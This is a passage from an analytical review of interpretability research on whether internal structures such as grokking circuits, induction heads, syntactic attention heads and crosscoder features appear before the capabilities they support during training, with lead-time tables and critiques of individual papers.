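A result from one arithmetic task might be specific to that task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as performing both in turn. The order matters, unlike in addition. They used a network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained it on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs, and kept the weight decay at 1.

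The network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices for a and b. For every candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the product's diagonal entries. That total is largest when c is the same as the combined rearrangement, because the product is then the matrix that leaves everything in place. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

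Mathematicians call a system of matrices like this a representation. S5 has several that a network could use, and the main network used two. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation, made of four-by-four matrices, distinguishes all 120 rearrangements. Chughtai and colleagues defined restricted loss by keeping these two representations and excluded loss by removing them, and found the same three phases. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000.

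The standard representation, which accounts for nearly all of the network's performance, appeared in the logits only around epoch 50,000. The lead over behaviour is therefore much shorter if measured from that point than from the start of circuit formation. Removing the standard representation from the finished network raised the loss to 7.23, while removing the sign representation raised it to only 0.0006.

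| Task and internal measure | Structure onset | Behavioural onset | Lead time | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, start of circuit formation | 1,400 | 9,400 | 8,000 | 6.7 |
| S5, start of circuit formation | 2,200 | 87,000 | 84,800 | 40 |
| S5, standard representation appears | About 50,000 | 87,000 | About 37,000 | 1.7 |

Both S5 figures describe the same run. The 37,000-step lead is more convincing because it starts when the network acquires the component it needs to solve the task.

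The sign representation appeared around epoch 250, but it would have given false alarms as a warning of generalisation. Chughtai and colleagues report that networks consistently learned it early, even when they later failed to generalise.

Across 50 seeds, Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks differed in how many representations they learned and which ones. With one seed, the test loss fell, levelled off and fell again after the network learned another representation around epoch 100,000. The general method was the same each time, but the details of one finished network were not a reliable guide to those of another.

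### Hindsight and the date of the jump

Restricted and excluded loss could not have given advance warning during the original run, because Nanda and colleagues had to take the key frequencies from the finished network. Networks trained from other seeds used different frequencies, and had three or four key frequencies instead of five.

Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in a footnote. Modulo 113, there are only 56 distinct frequencies, so an observer can remove each one in turn, calculate the excluded loss each time and take the highest value. They report that the resulting curves are broadly similar to the originals. An observer could use this measure during training without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but would still have to know that the network is learning modular addition and will do so with waves.

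Even then, an observer could not use the start of circuit formation to predict when the network would generalise. All five networks with the original design finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but they generalised at different times. The later rise in excluded loss is more informative, at least about whether the network will generalise, because it did not occur in the run without weight decay.

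Later theory relies less on hindsight. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training where each frequency develops independently, the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. The winner is the frequency with the lowest starting value of a quantity that an observer could calculate before training, and the ranking does not change afterwards. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that something like this might be possible. The result can be used to predict which frequency will dominate, but not when the test loss will fall.

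Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, do predict a date, but for a much simpler model. Its inputs contain one weak feature that always reveals the correct label and several hundred random features that carry no information about it. The model quickly uses the random features to fit most of the training examples, while its reliance on the useful feature grows slowly along an S-shaped curve. Without weight decay, the time t that this reliance takes to grow from a starting level s to a target level r, on a scale where 1 is full reliance, is approximately:

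t = (1 / 2εq) × ln[r(1 − s) / s(1 − r)]

Here ε is the strength of the useful feature, and q is the share of the variation in the training labels that the random features cannot fit. Halving ε doubles the wait. In simulations with 400 training examples, the models reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about the predicted times.

Weight decay slows the growth of the useful feature in this model, the opposite of its effect in modular addition, and too much of it keeps the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. The formula also depends on quantities that Gning and Dohmatob know because they built the task. Their useful feature is present in the input from the start, whereas a transformer learning modular addition has to construct its waves before it can use them.

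## Induction heads and in-context learning

The modular addition circuit formed in small networks trained only on that task. Researchers can test the same idea in language models trained on ordinary text by studying induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Many researchers link these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input without any change to its weights. For example, a model can predict an invented surname that was not in its training data when the matching first name appears a second time.

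### Copying in two steps

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the sequence "plum cart seven owl cart", the words are unrelated, so ordinary word associations do not help predict the next one. But if the text is repeating, the next word should be "seven".

The previous-token head acts first. At each position, it attends to the token just before and adds a record of that token to the running total.

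| Position | Token | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | None |
| 2 | cart | After "plum" |
| 3 | seven | After "cart" |
| 4 | owl | After "seven" |
| 5 | cart | After "owl" |

The induction head acts in a later layer. At position 5 the current token is "cart", so the head attends to position 3, which is marked "after cart", and copies the token there, "seven", into the prediction. The induction head can't use the marks until they are in place, so a transformer of ordinary width needs at least two layers of attention for this task.

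Researchers find induction heads by feeding a model a string of random tokens twice in a row. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) use 50 tokens in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a head places on the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, or induction score. A previous-token score instead measures attention to the token immediately before. Researchers can compute both scores at any checkpoint without waiting for training to finish, but only because they already know how induction heads work.

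### Heads and learning that arrive together

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and that in-context learning improves sharply in the same window, in models of many sizes. Aoyama and colleagues put this window at 1 to 3 billion tokens of training. Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so for them it would be roughly steps 480 to 1,430 of 143,000.

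Induction heads form and in-context learning improves in the same window of training, and neither change measurably comes first. Something else in that window might cause both. Even if the heads cause the improvement, a developer who found them at one checkpoint would probably find better in-context learning at that checkpoint too.

Interventions can settle whether induction heads matter. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, credit Olsson and colleagues with extensive evidence that these heads have a causal role in in-context learning. Baherwani and colleagues ran their patching experiment on repeating numbers, completing patterns and choosing which of two people a sentence should name next. The more heads they patched, up to 16, the more of the capability appeared. Copying a sequence of numbers required both a previous-token head and a copying head.

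In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) removed individual heads to see which ones copying depended on. In the smallest Pythia model he tested, shortly after copying appeared, exactly two heads were individually necessary for it: a previous-token head and an induction head. By the end of training, the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models had spare copies of both. Removing any single head from these models left accuracy unchanged at 95 per cent, so someone who ablated only the finished models, one head at a time, would have concluded that no head mattered.

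These experiments show that the heads are part of the mechanism, but not that they form before the capability appears, because a cause can take effect immediately. The patching results even suggest that any delay between the two is short. If supplying the right attention patterns produces most of the capability one checkpoint early, the rest of the network was nearly ready and the patterns were the last part to develop.

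Baherwani and colleagues found the same bottleneck in a synthetic task where they knew the correct pattern in advance. The plateau in the loss lasted longer with longer inputs. When they nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every input length. Any useful warning would therefore have to come from a part that forms before the last one, and the previous-token head is the obvious candidate.

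### Stages on the way to induction

The outputs also change before an induction head is working. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences of two to eight symbols. The probabilities of one symbol following another kept changing, so the model had to infer them from the current sequence. Aoyama and colleagues describe three stages in the model's predictions. It first treated all symbols as equally likely, then favoured the symbols that had appeared most often in the sequence, and finally favoured those that had most often followed the current symbol. Only the last stage needs induction heads, so a test that scores the model's probabilities would detect some in-context learning before the heads form.

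Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, also divide training into stages, using the local learning coefficient, a measure of the geometry of the loss. Dong objects that this approach identifies stages after the fact and gives no rate at which a circuit forms. The timing of the stages is also not fixed. Aoyama and colleagues expect it to shift with the number of distinct tokens, citing *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024).

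Theory gives some reason to expect the previous-token head to form first and the induction head soon after. Lavie and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies the previous-token component as the main difficulty in learning the whole circuit. If so, the hardest part of the learning is done once the previous-token head has formed, and the capability should appear soon afterwards.

### A ratio of 1.24

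Dong measured that lead on public checkpoints. For each model, he found the training step at which the highest previous-token score of any head passed 0.5, and did the same for the induction score. In five Pythia models, the induction score passed 0.5 at 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token score did. He then used the same ratio to predict induction onset in six other Pythia models. The median error was 5 per cent, and all six predictions fell within the 25 per cent margin he had set in advance. With other thresholds and ways of interpolating between checkpoints, the median error ranged from 4.4 to 13 per cent. In OLMo-1B, a language model from a different family, the ratio was 1.244.

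This is one of the few forecasts in this literature based on a rule fixed on some models and tested on others. But both scores measure attention, so the 1.24 ratio shows how much earlier one internal structure appears than another. Calculating the lead over behaviour requires combining it with Dong's other ratios. In the two largest models on which he tested few-shot labelling, where a model learns to label items from a few examples in its input, the skill appeared at steps 3,933 and 3,822, about five times the step count for induction. Induction therefore appeared at roughly step 775, and the other approximate dates below are calculated from that figure.

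| Structure | What follows | Structure onset | Later onset | Lead time | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Induction head | 625 | 775 | 150 | 1.24 |
| Previous-token head | In-context learning on real text | 625 | 720 to 750 | 95 to 125 | 1.15 to 1.20 |
| Induction head | In-context learning on real text | 775 | 720 to 750 | −55 to −25 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Induction head | Exact copying | 775 | 985 | 210 | 1.27 |
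| Induction head | Few-shot labelling | 775 | 3,900 | 3,100 | About 5 |

Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so every date in the table except the last falls in that gap. Dong estimated those dates by interpolation. For example, if the previous-token score rises from 0.4 at step 512 to 0.9 at step 1,000, and the induction score rises from 0.1 to 0.7, interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives steps 585 and 800 as the dates when they reach 0.5, a ratio of 1.37. But the readings show only that the previous-token score was further along at step 512. They could be the same if both scores jumped at step 900.

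One of Dong's results does not have this weakness. He also predicted induction onset, with a median error of 12.8 per cent, from a single attention score at step 512, when the induction score was still at its baseline in every model. This is better evidence that something informative happens inside the network before onset. The usable lead is about 260 steps, or less than 0.2 per cent of a Pythia run, before subtracting any time spent on analysis.

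The OLMo result is weaker evidence than its match to within 0.003 suggests. Dong counts OLMo among the families with closely spaced early checkpoints, but Aoyama and colleagues left it out of their study because its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The first comes after 4 billion tokens, and they think induction heads have probably formed by then. If they are right about the checkpoints Dong used, the match depends almost entirely on interpolation.

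The six test models also make an easy test of Dong's rule. Five are Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the same text, and the sixth is Pythia-1B. All Pythia models process the same number of tokens per step, and Aoyama and colleagues find that model size has no detectable effect on when induction heads form. Predicting the average onset from the first five models might therefore have worked about as well. Dong compared his rule with predictions from 200 randomly chosen heads, which had an error of 42.5 per cent. This shows that the choice of head matters, but not that the rule beats the simpler forecast.

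Dong offers an explanation for the ratio as well. He argues that a circuit forms when its missing parts happen to align at the same time, and that the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts:

lead ratio = e^(β(K − 1))

Here K is the number of parts and β is the penalty for each additional part. An induction circuit has two parts, so a ratio of 1.24 implies a β of about 0.22. The circuit for choosing between two people has four parts by his count and a ratio of 2.1, which implies a β of about 0.25. The agreement is suggestive, but he acknowledges that he made this comparison after seeing the results.

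The derivation also assumes that the waits are memoryless, as in radioactive decay. Such waits vary widely around their average, so we should not expect a formula for the average to predict single runs to within 5 per cent. The ratio is better supported as a pattern observed in Pythia than as a consequence of the theory.

Dong is an independent researcher working alone, and the paper does not appear to have been peer reviewed. Its reference list gets several authors' names wrong for both papers whose conclusions it disputes. But he reports failed predictions and withdrawn claims at length, and says that anyone can recompute his numbers from the files he released. Until someone recomputes them, or repeats the test with more closely spaced checkpoints, the 1.24 result is promising but rests on one source.

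### From induction heads to behaviour

Dong also reports that the mechanism came first in all 15 pairings of a model with a task. This is hard to reconcile with the ratios of 0.93 to 0.97, which place in-context learning on real text slightly ahead of the induction score. The count may exclude those comparisons, or "mechanism" may refer to the previous-token head, which precedes everything else in the table. Dong describes in-context learning and induction as simultaneous, which is the safest reading because a difference of 25 to 55 steps means little when the nearest checkpoints are 488 steps apart. That reading also agrees with what Olsson and colleagues found.

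The order is clearer for exact copying. Aoyama and colleagues tracked how often a model's top prediction was correct on the repeated random tokens, and this accuracy always rose after the prefix-matching score. They fitted a separate equation to the onset of each measure. At Pythia's settings, the equations predict onsets at about step 410 for the prefix-matching score and step 450 for accuracy, a lead time of about 40 steps and a lead ratio of 1.1. These dates are earlier than Dong's because Aoyama and colleagues date an onset to the start of the rise, while he dates it to when the score passes 0.5.

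Even this small lead is partly due to the scoring, since accuracy gives no credit until the correct token ranks first. When Aoyama and colleagues used the token's average rank instead, it improved at about the same time as the heads changed. Their equations imply a much longer lead for small batches. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each step, the head score would start to rise at about step 2,900 and accuracy at about step 9,200. But in a run they show with the same batch size and shorter sequences, accuracy rises shortly after the head score, so the equations may exaggerate the gap.

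Few-shot labelling has the only lead in the table that a developer could comfortably use, but induction heads do not reliably predict whether or when the skill will appear. In Dong's tests, the 160-million-weight model learned it only around step 12,400. If its induction heads formed at about the same step as in the larger models, the ratio between the two steps was nearer 16 than 5. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, never learned the skill in 143,000 steps, although Aoyama and colleagues include it among the models that formed induction heads. A developer relying on the heads would have wrongly expected this model to learn the skill.

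Aoyama and colleagues note that *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) attributes few-shot learning to a different set of heads, called function vector heads. If that is right, the formation of induction heads may be a step towards few-shot learning or may simply happen earlier, and we cannot tell which from timing alone.

The previous-token head can also give false alarms. In another experiment, Dong trained Pythia models on plain text and later added passages of repeated tokens, which encourage induction heads. When he added them at the start, the heads formed after about 500 steps. When he waited 600 or 1,200 steps, they took about 1,100. When he waited 3,600 steps, they did not form in the next 4,400. The previous-token head kept getting stronger throughout the plain-text period, so an observer who relied on the 1.24 ratio would have expected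 an induction head, but none formed during the run.

The ordinary loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. Dong traced the failure to the attention patterns. Resetting only the weights that determine where heads attend allowed induction heads to form in all six models, while resetting the weights that determine what heads pass on helped in none. Apparently, the remaining heads had settled into other patterns and could no longer learn the induction pattern. These runs processed far fewer tokens per step than normal pretraining, so the step counts do not apply to a real run, but the order of events is still a counterexample.

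Dong also has not shown directly that a stronger previous-token head makes induction appear earlier. He tried four times to vary the head's strength and measure the effect, but each attempt failed because other heads in the model could do the same job. He has good evidence that the circuit needs the previous-token head, reasonable evidence that the head comes first, and weaker evidence that its growth determines when induction appears.

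He found that, before induction formed, the model scored below chance on tasks where it chooses between alternatives. He treats this as a correlation without a known cause. If it holds up, developers could look for this warning sign in the outputs without examining the attention heads.

### Forecasts from the training settings

It may be possible to predict when induction heads form before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with many combinations of batch size, the number of sequences in each step, and context size, the length of each sequence. They added six Pythia models, for 35 in total, and found that a simple equation fitted the onset of induction heads:

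U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps, B the batch size and C the context size. Induction heads start to form after about 23 per cent fewer steps when the batch size is doubled, and about 35 per cent fewer when the context size is doubled. But each step then includes more text, so the models have processed more text in total by the time the heads form.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because they convert steps to tokens by multiplying both the predicted and observed values by batch size (B) and context length (C), which vary enormously between models. In a stricter test, the equation was fitted to four fifths of the models and accounted for 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in the number of steps for the rest, which is still a good forecast for such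 a simple equation.

Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often tokens recur in a sequence (frequency) and how often a recurring token is followed by the same token as last time (reliability). In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are recurrences, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5. At a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred, but at 0.3 or more they formed even when only a tenth of the tokens were recurrences.

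Dong found a similar threshold when he mixed passages of repeated tokens into plain text. In the 70-million-weight model, induction heads formed in none of 12 attempts when these passages made up 26 per cent of the mix or less. At 28 per cent, they formed in four of five attempts. Training on more text at a lower concentration did not help them form.

Forecasts like these need no internal measurement during the run. A precursor is therefore worth monitoring only if it predicts the date better than the batch size, the context size and the text already do.

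### The dispute over predictable timing

Two papers from June 2026 seem to contradict this evidence. Lavie and colleagues conclude that a previous-token head forms with no precursor signal, and Baherwani and colleagues describe capabilities as emerging at random points that depend on a model's initial weights. Dong calls his forecasts a direct counterexample to both, but the three papers mostly address different questions.

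Lavie and colleagues studied a network with a single attention layer, trained only to reproduce the token before each position. The network had two main options, to spread its attention evenly or to concentrate it on the previous token. They worked out which option fits the data best while keeping the weights small, then checked their theory against trained networks. Up to about 300 training sequences, even attention was the better option. Beyond that, previous-token attention was better, and the network's loss dropped abruptly. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change, like the freezing of water, a first-order phase transition.

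The abruptness came from softmax, the standard formula that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the previous-token pattern strengthened gradually as the amount of data grew, so an observer could have tracked it. Lavie and colleagues infer that monitoring may be fundamentally limited in what it can detect in standard transformers.

Lavie and colleagues plot their results against the amount of training data, and each point is a separate network at the end of its training. According to their theory, a finished network trained on slightly too little data shows no sign that a little more would change its behaviour. The theory does not describe the steps within a single run, where the weights change by small amounts and a partly formed pattern could be visible. They also derive an equation for the critical amount of data that closely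 matches their experiments across different sequence lengths and vocabularies, so the onset is predictable in that sense.

Lavie and colleagues' result also concerns only the previous-token head, which is where Dong's forecast begins. That head could appear without warning and still be an early sign of the induction head that follows. They say the next step is to study a two-layer model with both heads, and that they do not know whether the transition would be of the same kind.

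Dong's results also conflict less with those of Baherwani and colleagues than they seem to. Baherwani and colleagues found that the date varies with the random seed, so it cannot be forecast exactly from the training settings alone. An observer might still be able to forecast it partway through a run, from a part of the circuit that has already formed. Dong's test models differ in size and training text, but he did not test repeated seeds, so his results cannot refute a claim about seeds.

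Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three seeds each and found that the onset of induction heads varied little, with standard deviations of roughly 2 to 16 per cent. The dates for repetition in Baherwani and colleagues' work were widely scattered, but the two groups' measures may explain the difference. Aoyama and colleagues used a prefix-matching score, which averages over many random tokens and takes the best head in the model, while Baherwani and colleagues checked whether the model's top answer to one particular prompt was correct. Induction heads may therefore form at a fairly regular point in training, even though the point at which a model first uses them successfully on a given task varies widely.

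The ten-seed Pythia runs would allow a direct test. If the runs that form the previous-token head early also learn to copy early, the head's timing helps predict when copying appears, beyond what the training settings predict. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, which would make the timing less precise, so someone would have to retrain the models through that stretch and save checkpoints more often.

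## Grammar and other features in language-model pretraining

Existing checkpoints don't clearly show whether induction heads form before in-context learning appears. The order is clearer for grammar, and researchers have also tried blocking the internal structure during training to see whether the capability still appears. In the main study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a masked language model that learns by predicting a hidden 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage from the words on both sides.

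### Attention that follows grammar

Most words in a sentence depend grammatically on another word, called the parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Some attention heads in BERT specialise in one such relation, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure and measure it with the unlabelled attachment score (UAS).

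1. For each head and each word, find the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. That word is the head's guess at the parent.
2. For each type of grammatical relation, keep the head whose guesses are most often right.
3. Calculate the share of words, across all relations, whose parent the chosen heads identify correctly.

The correct answers come from 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents with labelled grammar. Like the induction score, UAS can be measured at any checkpoint, but only by someone who already knows what to look for.

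The behavioural measure was BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Chen and colleagues date each onset to the sharpest upward bend in the curve, which is the step t that maximises

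[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ is a fixed number of steps. An observer can find this point only in hindsight, because it depends on later values.

### Two onsets in one drop in loss

BERT's loss falls steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS jumps as the drop begins, then levels off while the loss keeps falling. BLiMP accuracy starts rising more steeply in the second part of the drop. Chen and colleagues mark the two onsets on graphs but don't give the step numbers. Both onsets fall within the drop, so the lead time is at most about 10,000 steps and the lead ratio at most 1.5.

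The order was the same in all three of their runs, which differed only in random seed. UAS jumped at a consistent time, although it was more stable afterwards in some runs than in others. They also checked five public BERT runs, in which both UAS and BLiMP accuracy rose within the first 20,000 steps. The saved checkpoints were too far apart to show which rose first, so the evidence for the order comes only from the first three runs.

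Neither the scoring nor the training schedule explains the jumps. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the acceptable sentence. The learning rate stopped rising at step 10,000, well before either jump began.

The lead is of limited use, however, because UAS and the ordinary loss start to change together. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which researchers train the model a little further before testing it, also start to change then. Someone watching only the loss would have noticed a change just as early, but without the evidence from UAS that it involved grammar.

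### Suppressing the structure

Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss to test whether grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. The term is the sum of the largest attention weights between grammatically related words, multiplied by a constant, λ. It penalises the structure when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

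| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared. The structure seems necessary for the sudden improvement and for the full score. But the suppressed model still scored 67 per cent, which preserves about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, and Chen and colleagues note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost. Their conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar is therefore too strong if it means that a model can't learn grammar without it.

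The model with encouraged structure had a much higher loss than the ordinary model but matched it on BLiMP, so a worse model does not automatically score worse on grammar. The penalty therefore may not simply have made the model worse at everything.

A more serious problem is that grammatically related words tend to be close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages the model from using nearby words in general. The suppressed models did rely less on the nearest words. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause might be something closely associated with the structure rather than the structure itself.

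Their best evidence for a connection is that the two onsets moved together. When they changed the strength or duration of the penalty so that the structure formed earlier or later, grammar still improved after it formed. An early event unrelated to grammar would not behave this way. When they encouraged the structure, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before UAS levelled off, so a partly formed structure may be enough for grammar to improve.

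The amount of structure in a finished model is much less informative. Across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, UAS did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. The models had nearly the same BLiMP scores, so there was little variation to explain. But the result also fits the idea that a model needs a certain amount of structure and gains nothing from more.

Experiments on trained models give weaker support than experiments during training. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compared interventions on specialised syntax heads and random heads. Intervening on the syntax heads had a significantly larger effect on grammatical predictions by only one of two measures, and grammatical information also reached the output by other routes. This is compatible with the results from BERT, since a structure could be important while a model learns grammar and partly redundant afterwards.

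### Brief suppression

Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps made it form sooner and more strongly once the penalty was removed. After 100,000 steps, this model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one (1.75 against 1.77) and did no worse on the other tests. But by step 300,000, both models had a loss of 1.55, and the differences on GLUE and BLiMP were not statistically significant.

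Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in UAS and eventually prevented it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a competing strategy that appears in suppressed models at about step 6,000, when their loss starts to fall sharply. These models seem to rely more on the general content of a passage than on local word order. Removing the penalty during this transition produced the worst models.

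This result is awkward for a developer who hopes to steer a run after an early warning, because the same intervention helped slightly, did lasting damage or changed what the model learned, depending on a difference of a few thousand steps.

### The same structure in next-token models

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted UAS to models that see only the preceding text. They took the structure to have formed at the first checkpoint where UAS passed a fixed threshold, a test that an observer can apply during training.

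In three Pythia models, UAS passed the threshold at about 512 million tokens, roughly the step 256 checkpoint, and BLiMP accuracy rose suddenly straight afterwards. If that rise first shows at the next checkpoint, step 512, the recorded lead is 256 steps. The true gap in that case could be anything from almost 0 to almost 384 steps, because the structure formed between steps 128 and 256 and accuracy rose between steps 256 and 512.

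In small GPT-2 models with one or two layers, BLiMP accuracy began to climb at about 4 million tokens, paused at 32 to 64 million while the attention structure formed, and then climbed again. The table gives the GPT-2 figures in tokens, which does not affect the ratios.

| Model and behaviour | Structure onset | Behavioural onset | Lead time | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BLiMP bends upwards | Step 20,000 or later | Step 30,000 or earlier | At most 10,000 steps | At most 1.5 |
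| Pythia, BLiMP rises | Step 256 | About step 512 | About 256 steps | About 2 |
| Small GPT-2, second BLiMP rise | 32–64 million tokens | About 64 million tokens | 0 to 32 million tokens | 1 to 2 |
| Small GPT-2, first BLiMP rise | 32–64 million tokens | About 4 million tokens | −60 to −28 million tokens | 0.06 to 0.13 |

The last row shows that whether internal structure changes first depends on which improvement counts as the capability. A model can pass some BLiMP items using only which short word sequences are common, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models do this early in training. The attention structure appears long after the first stage of learning grammar but before the second.

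Aoyama and Wilcox also repeated the suppression experiment on two-layer GPT-2 models, with two strengths of penalty. The stronger penalty kept UAS near zero throughout, while the weaker one let it rise briefly before it fell again. From the point where the structure normally forms, the unpenalised model did best on BLiMP and the most heavily penalised model did worst. This reproduces the main BERT result in a different kind of model, although the objection about nearby words applies too.

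They mainly studied how well a model's predictions match human reading times. The match usually improves early in training and then peaks or declines, and the peak tended to coincide with the formation of specialised heads. Suppressing the syntactic structure generally improved the match at the end of training. Here the structure forms at about the same time as the behaviour changes, not before it.

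### Matching features across checkpoints

UAS tracks one structure that linguists had already described. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders can find features that nobody specified in advance, which makes them attractive for studying how a whole model develops.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a list of features, almost all of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training it to use few features at a time encourages each one to represent something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

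Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints number their features independently. Feature 40 in one has no connection to feature 40 in the other, so nobody can look up when a given feature appeared. One solution is to train a single autoencoder on the final checkpoint and apply it to the earlier ones, but this works only for features that already have their final form.

A crosscoder learns one shared list for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give the equations, where x_c is the activation at checkpoint c and f is the list of features:

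f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

The first equation combines the activations from every checkpoint into one list, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from that list, using weights (W_dec^c) specific to that checkpoint. If a feature's reconstruction weights are close to zero at an early checkpoint and large at a later one, the feature formed in between. Similar weights at both checkpoints mean the feature was already present at the earlier one.

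Large weights do not show that a feature matters for a task, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate how far setting the feature to zero would shift the model's preference from the right word to the wrong one. They do this at each checkpoint and express each result as a share of the total across the compared checkpoints. For subject–verb agreement in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, a feature for plural nouns describing people had a share of 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion.

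### When features appear

In that Pythia model, accuracy on the agreement questions in BLiMP rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion. Early on, the features that mattered most responded to specific tokens, such as the ending "-ans" or the word "woman". Later ones responded to broader classes, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs.

Bayazit and colleagues do not measure whether internal changes come before changes in behaviour, and their design would make this difficult. They trained each crosscoder on two or three checkpoints, which they chose partly because accuracy had jumped there. Their measure of importance also depends on the outputs, so a feature that had formed but did not yet influence the answer would score close to zero, even though such a feature could serve as a warning. They add that features from very early checkpoints are harder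 to interpret.

The models' internal features changed extensively after accuracy had levelled off. In Pythia, new features gained influence between 4 and 286 billion tokens, while agreement accuracy stayed stable. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, languages such as French and Spanish came to share many more of their most important features between 55 and 341 billion tokens, again with similar accuracy. Judging by these tests, treating every new feature as the precursor of a new capability would have produced many false alarms.

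Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around one particular point in training, with more complex ones emerging later. They relate this to a two-stage account of pretraining, in which a statistical learning phase is followed by a feature learning phase. Like the early collapse in Billa's models, this point precedes nearly everything the model learns. Ge and colleagues also report causal connections between features and task performance, which is evidence that the features contribute to performance but not that they form before it improves.

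Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained one autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. They applied it to 25 checkpoints, using exam questions as inputs, and measured the share of its features that were active. The share was below 3 per cent during the first 1,000 steps. It rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000, fell by 32 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. By the end of training, it exceeded 99 per cent.

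A high share at the final checkpoint is expected because the autoencoder learned its features from that checkpoint. The figures for earlier checkpoints measure how closely the model's activations resembled their final form, which may differ from how much the model had learned.

Sawmya and colleagues report that physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy features were active from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business features appeared only after about step 10,000. It is doubtful that the early features represent these subjects, because a model that has barely begun training cannot have learned any physics. The late date for history is based on only three features, labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". All three also count towards economics and philosophy, which are in the early group.

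Sawmya and colleagues do not track the model's exam scores over training, so even a reliable date for a history feature would not show that the feature appeared before the scores improved.

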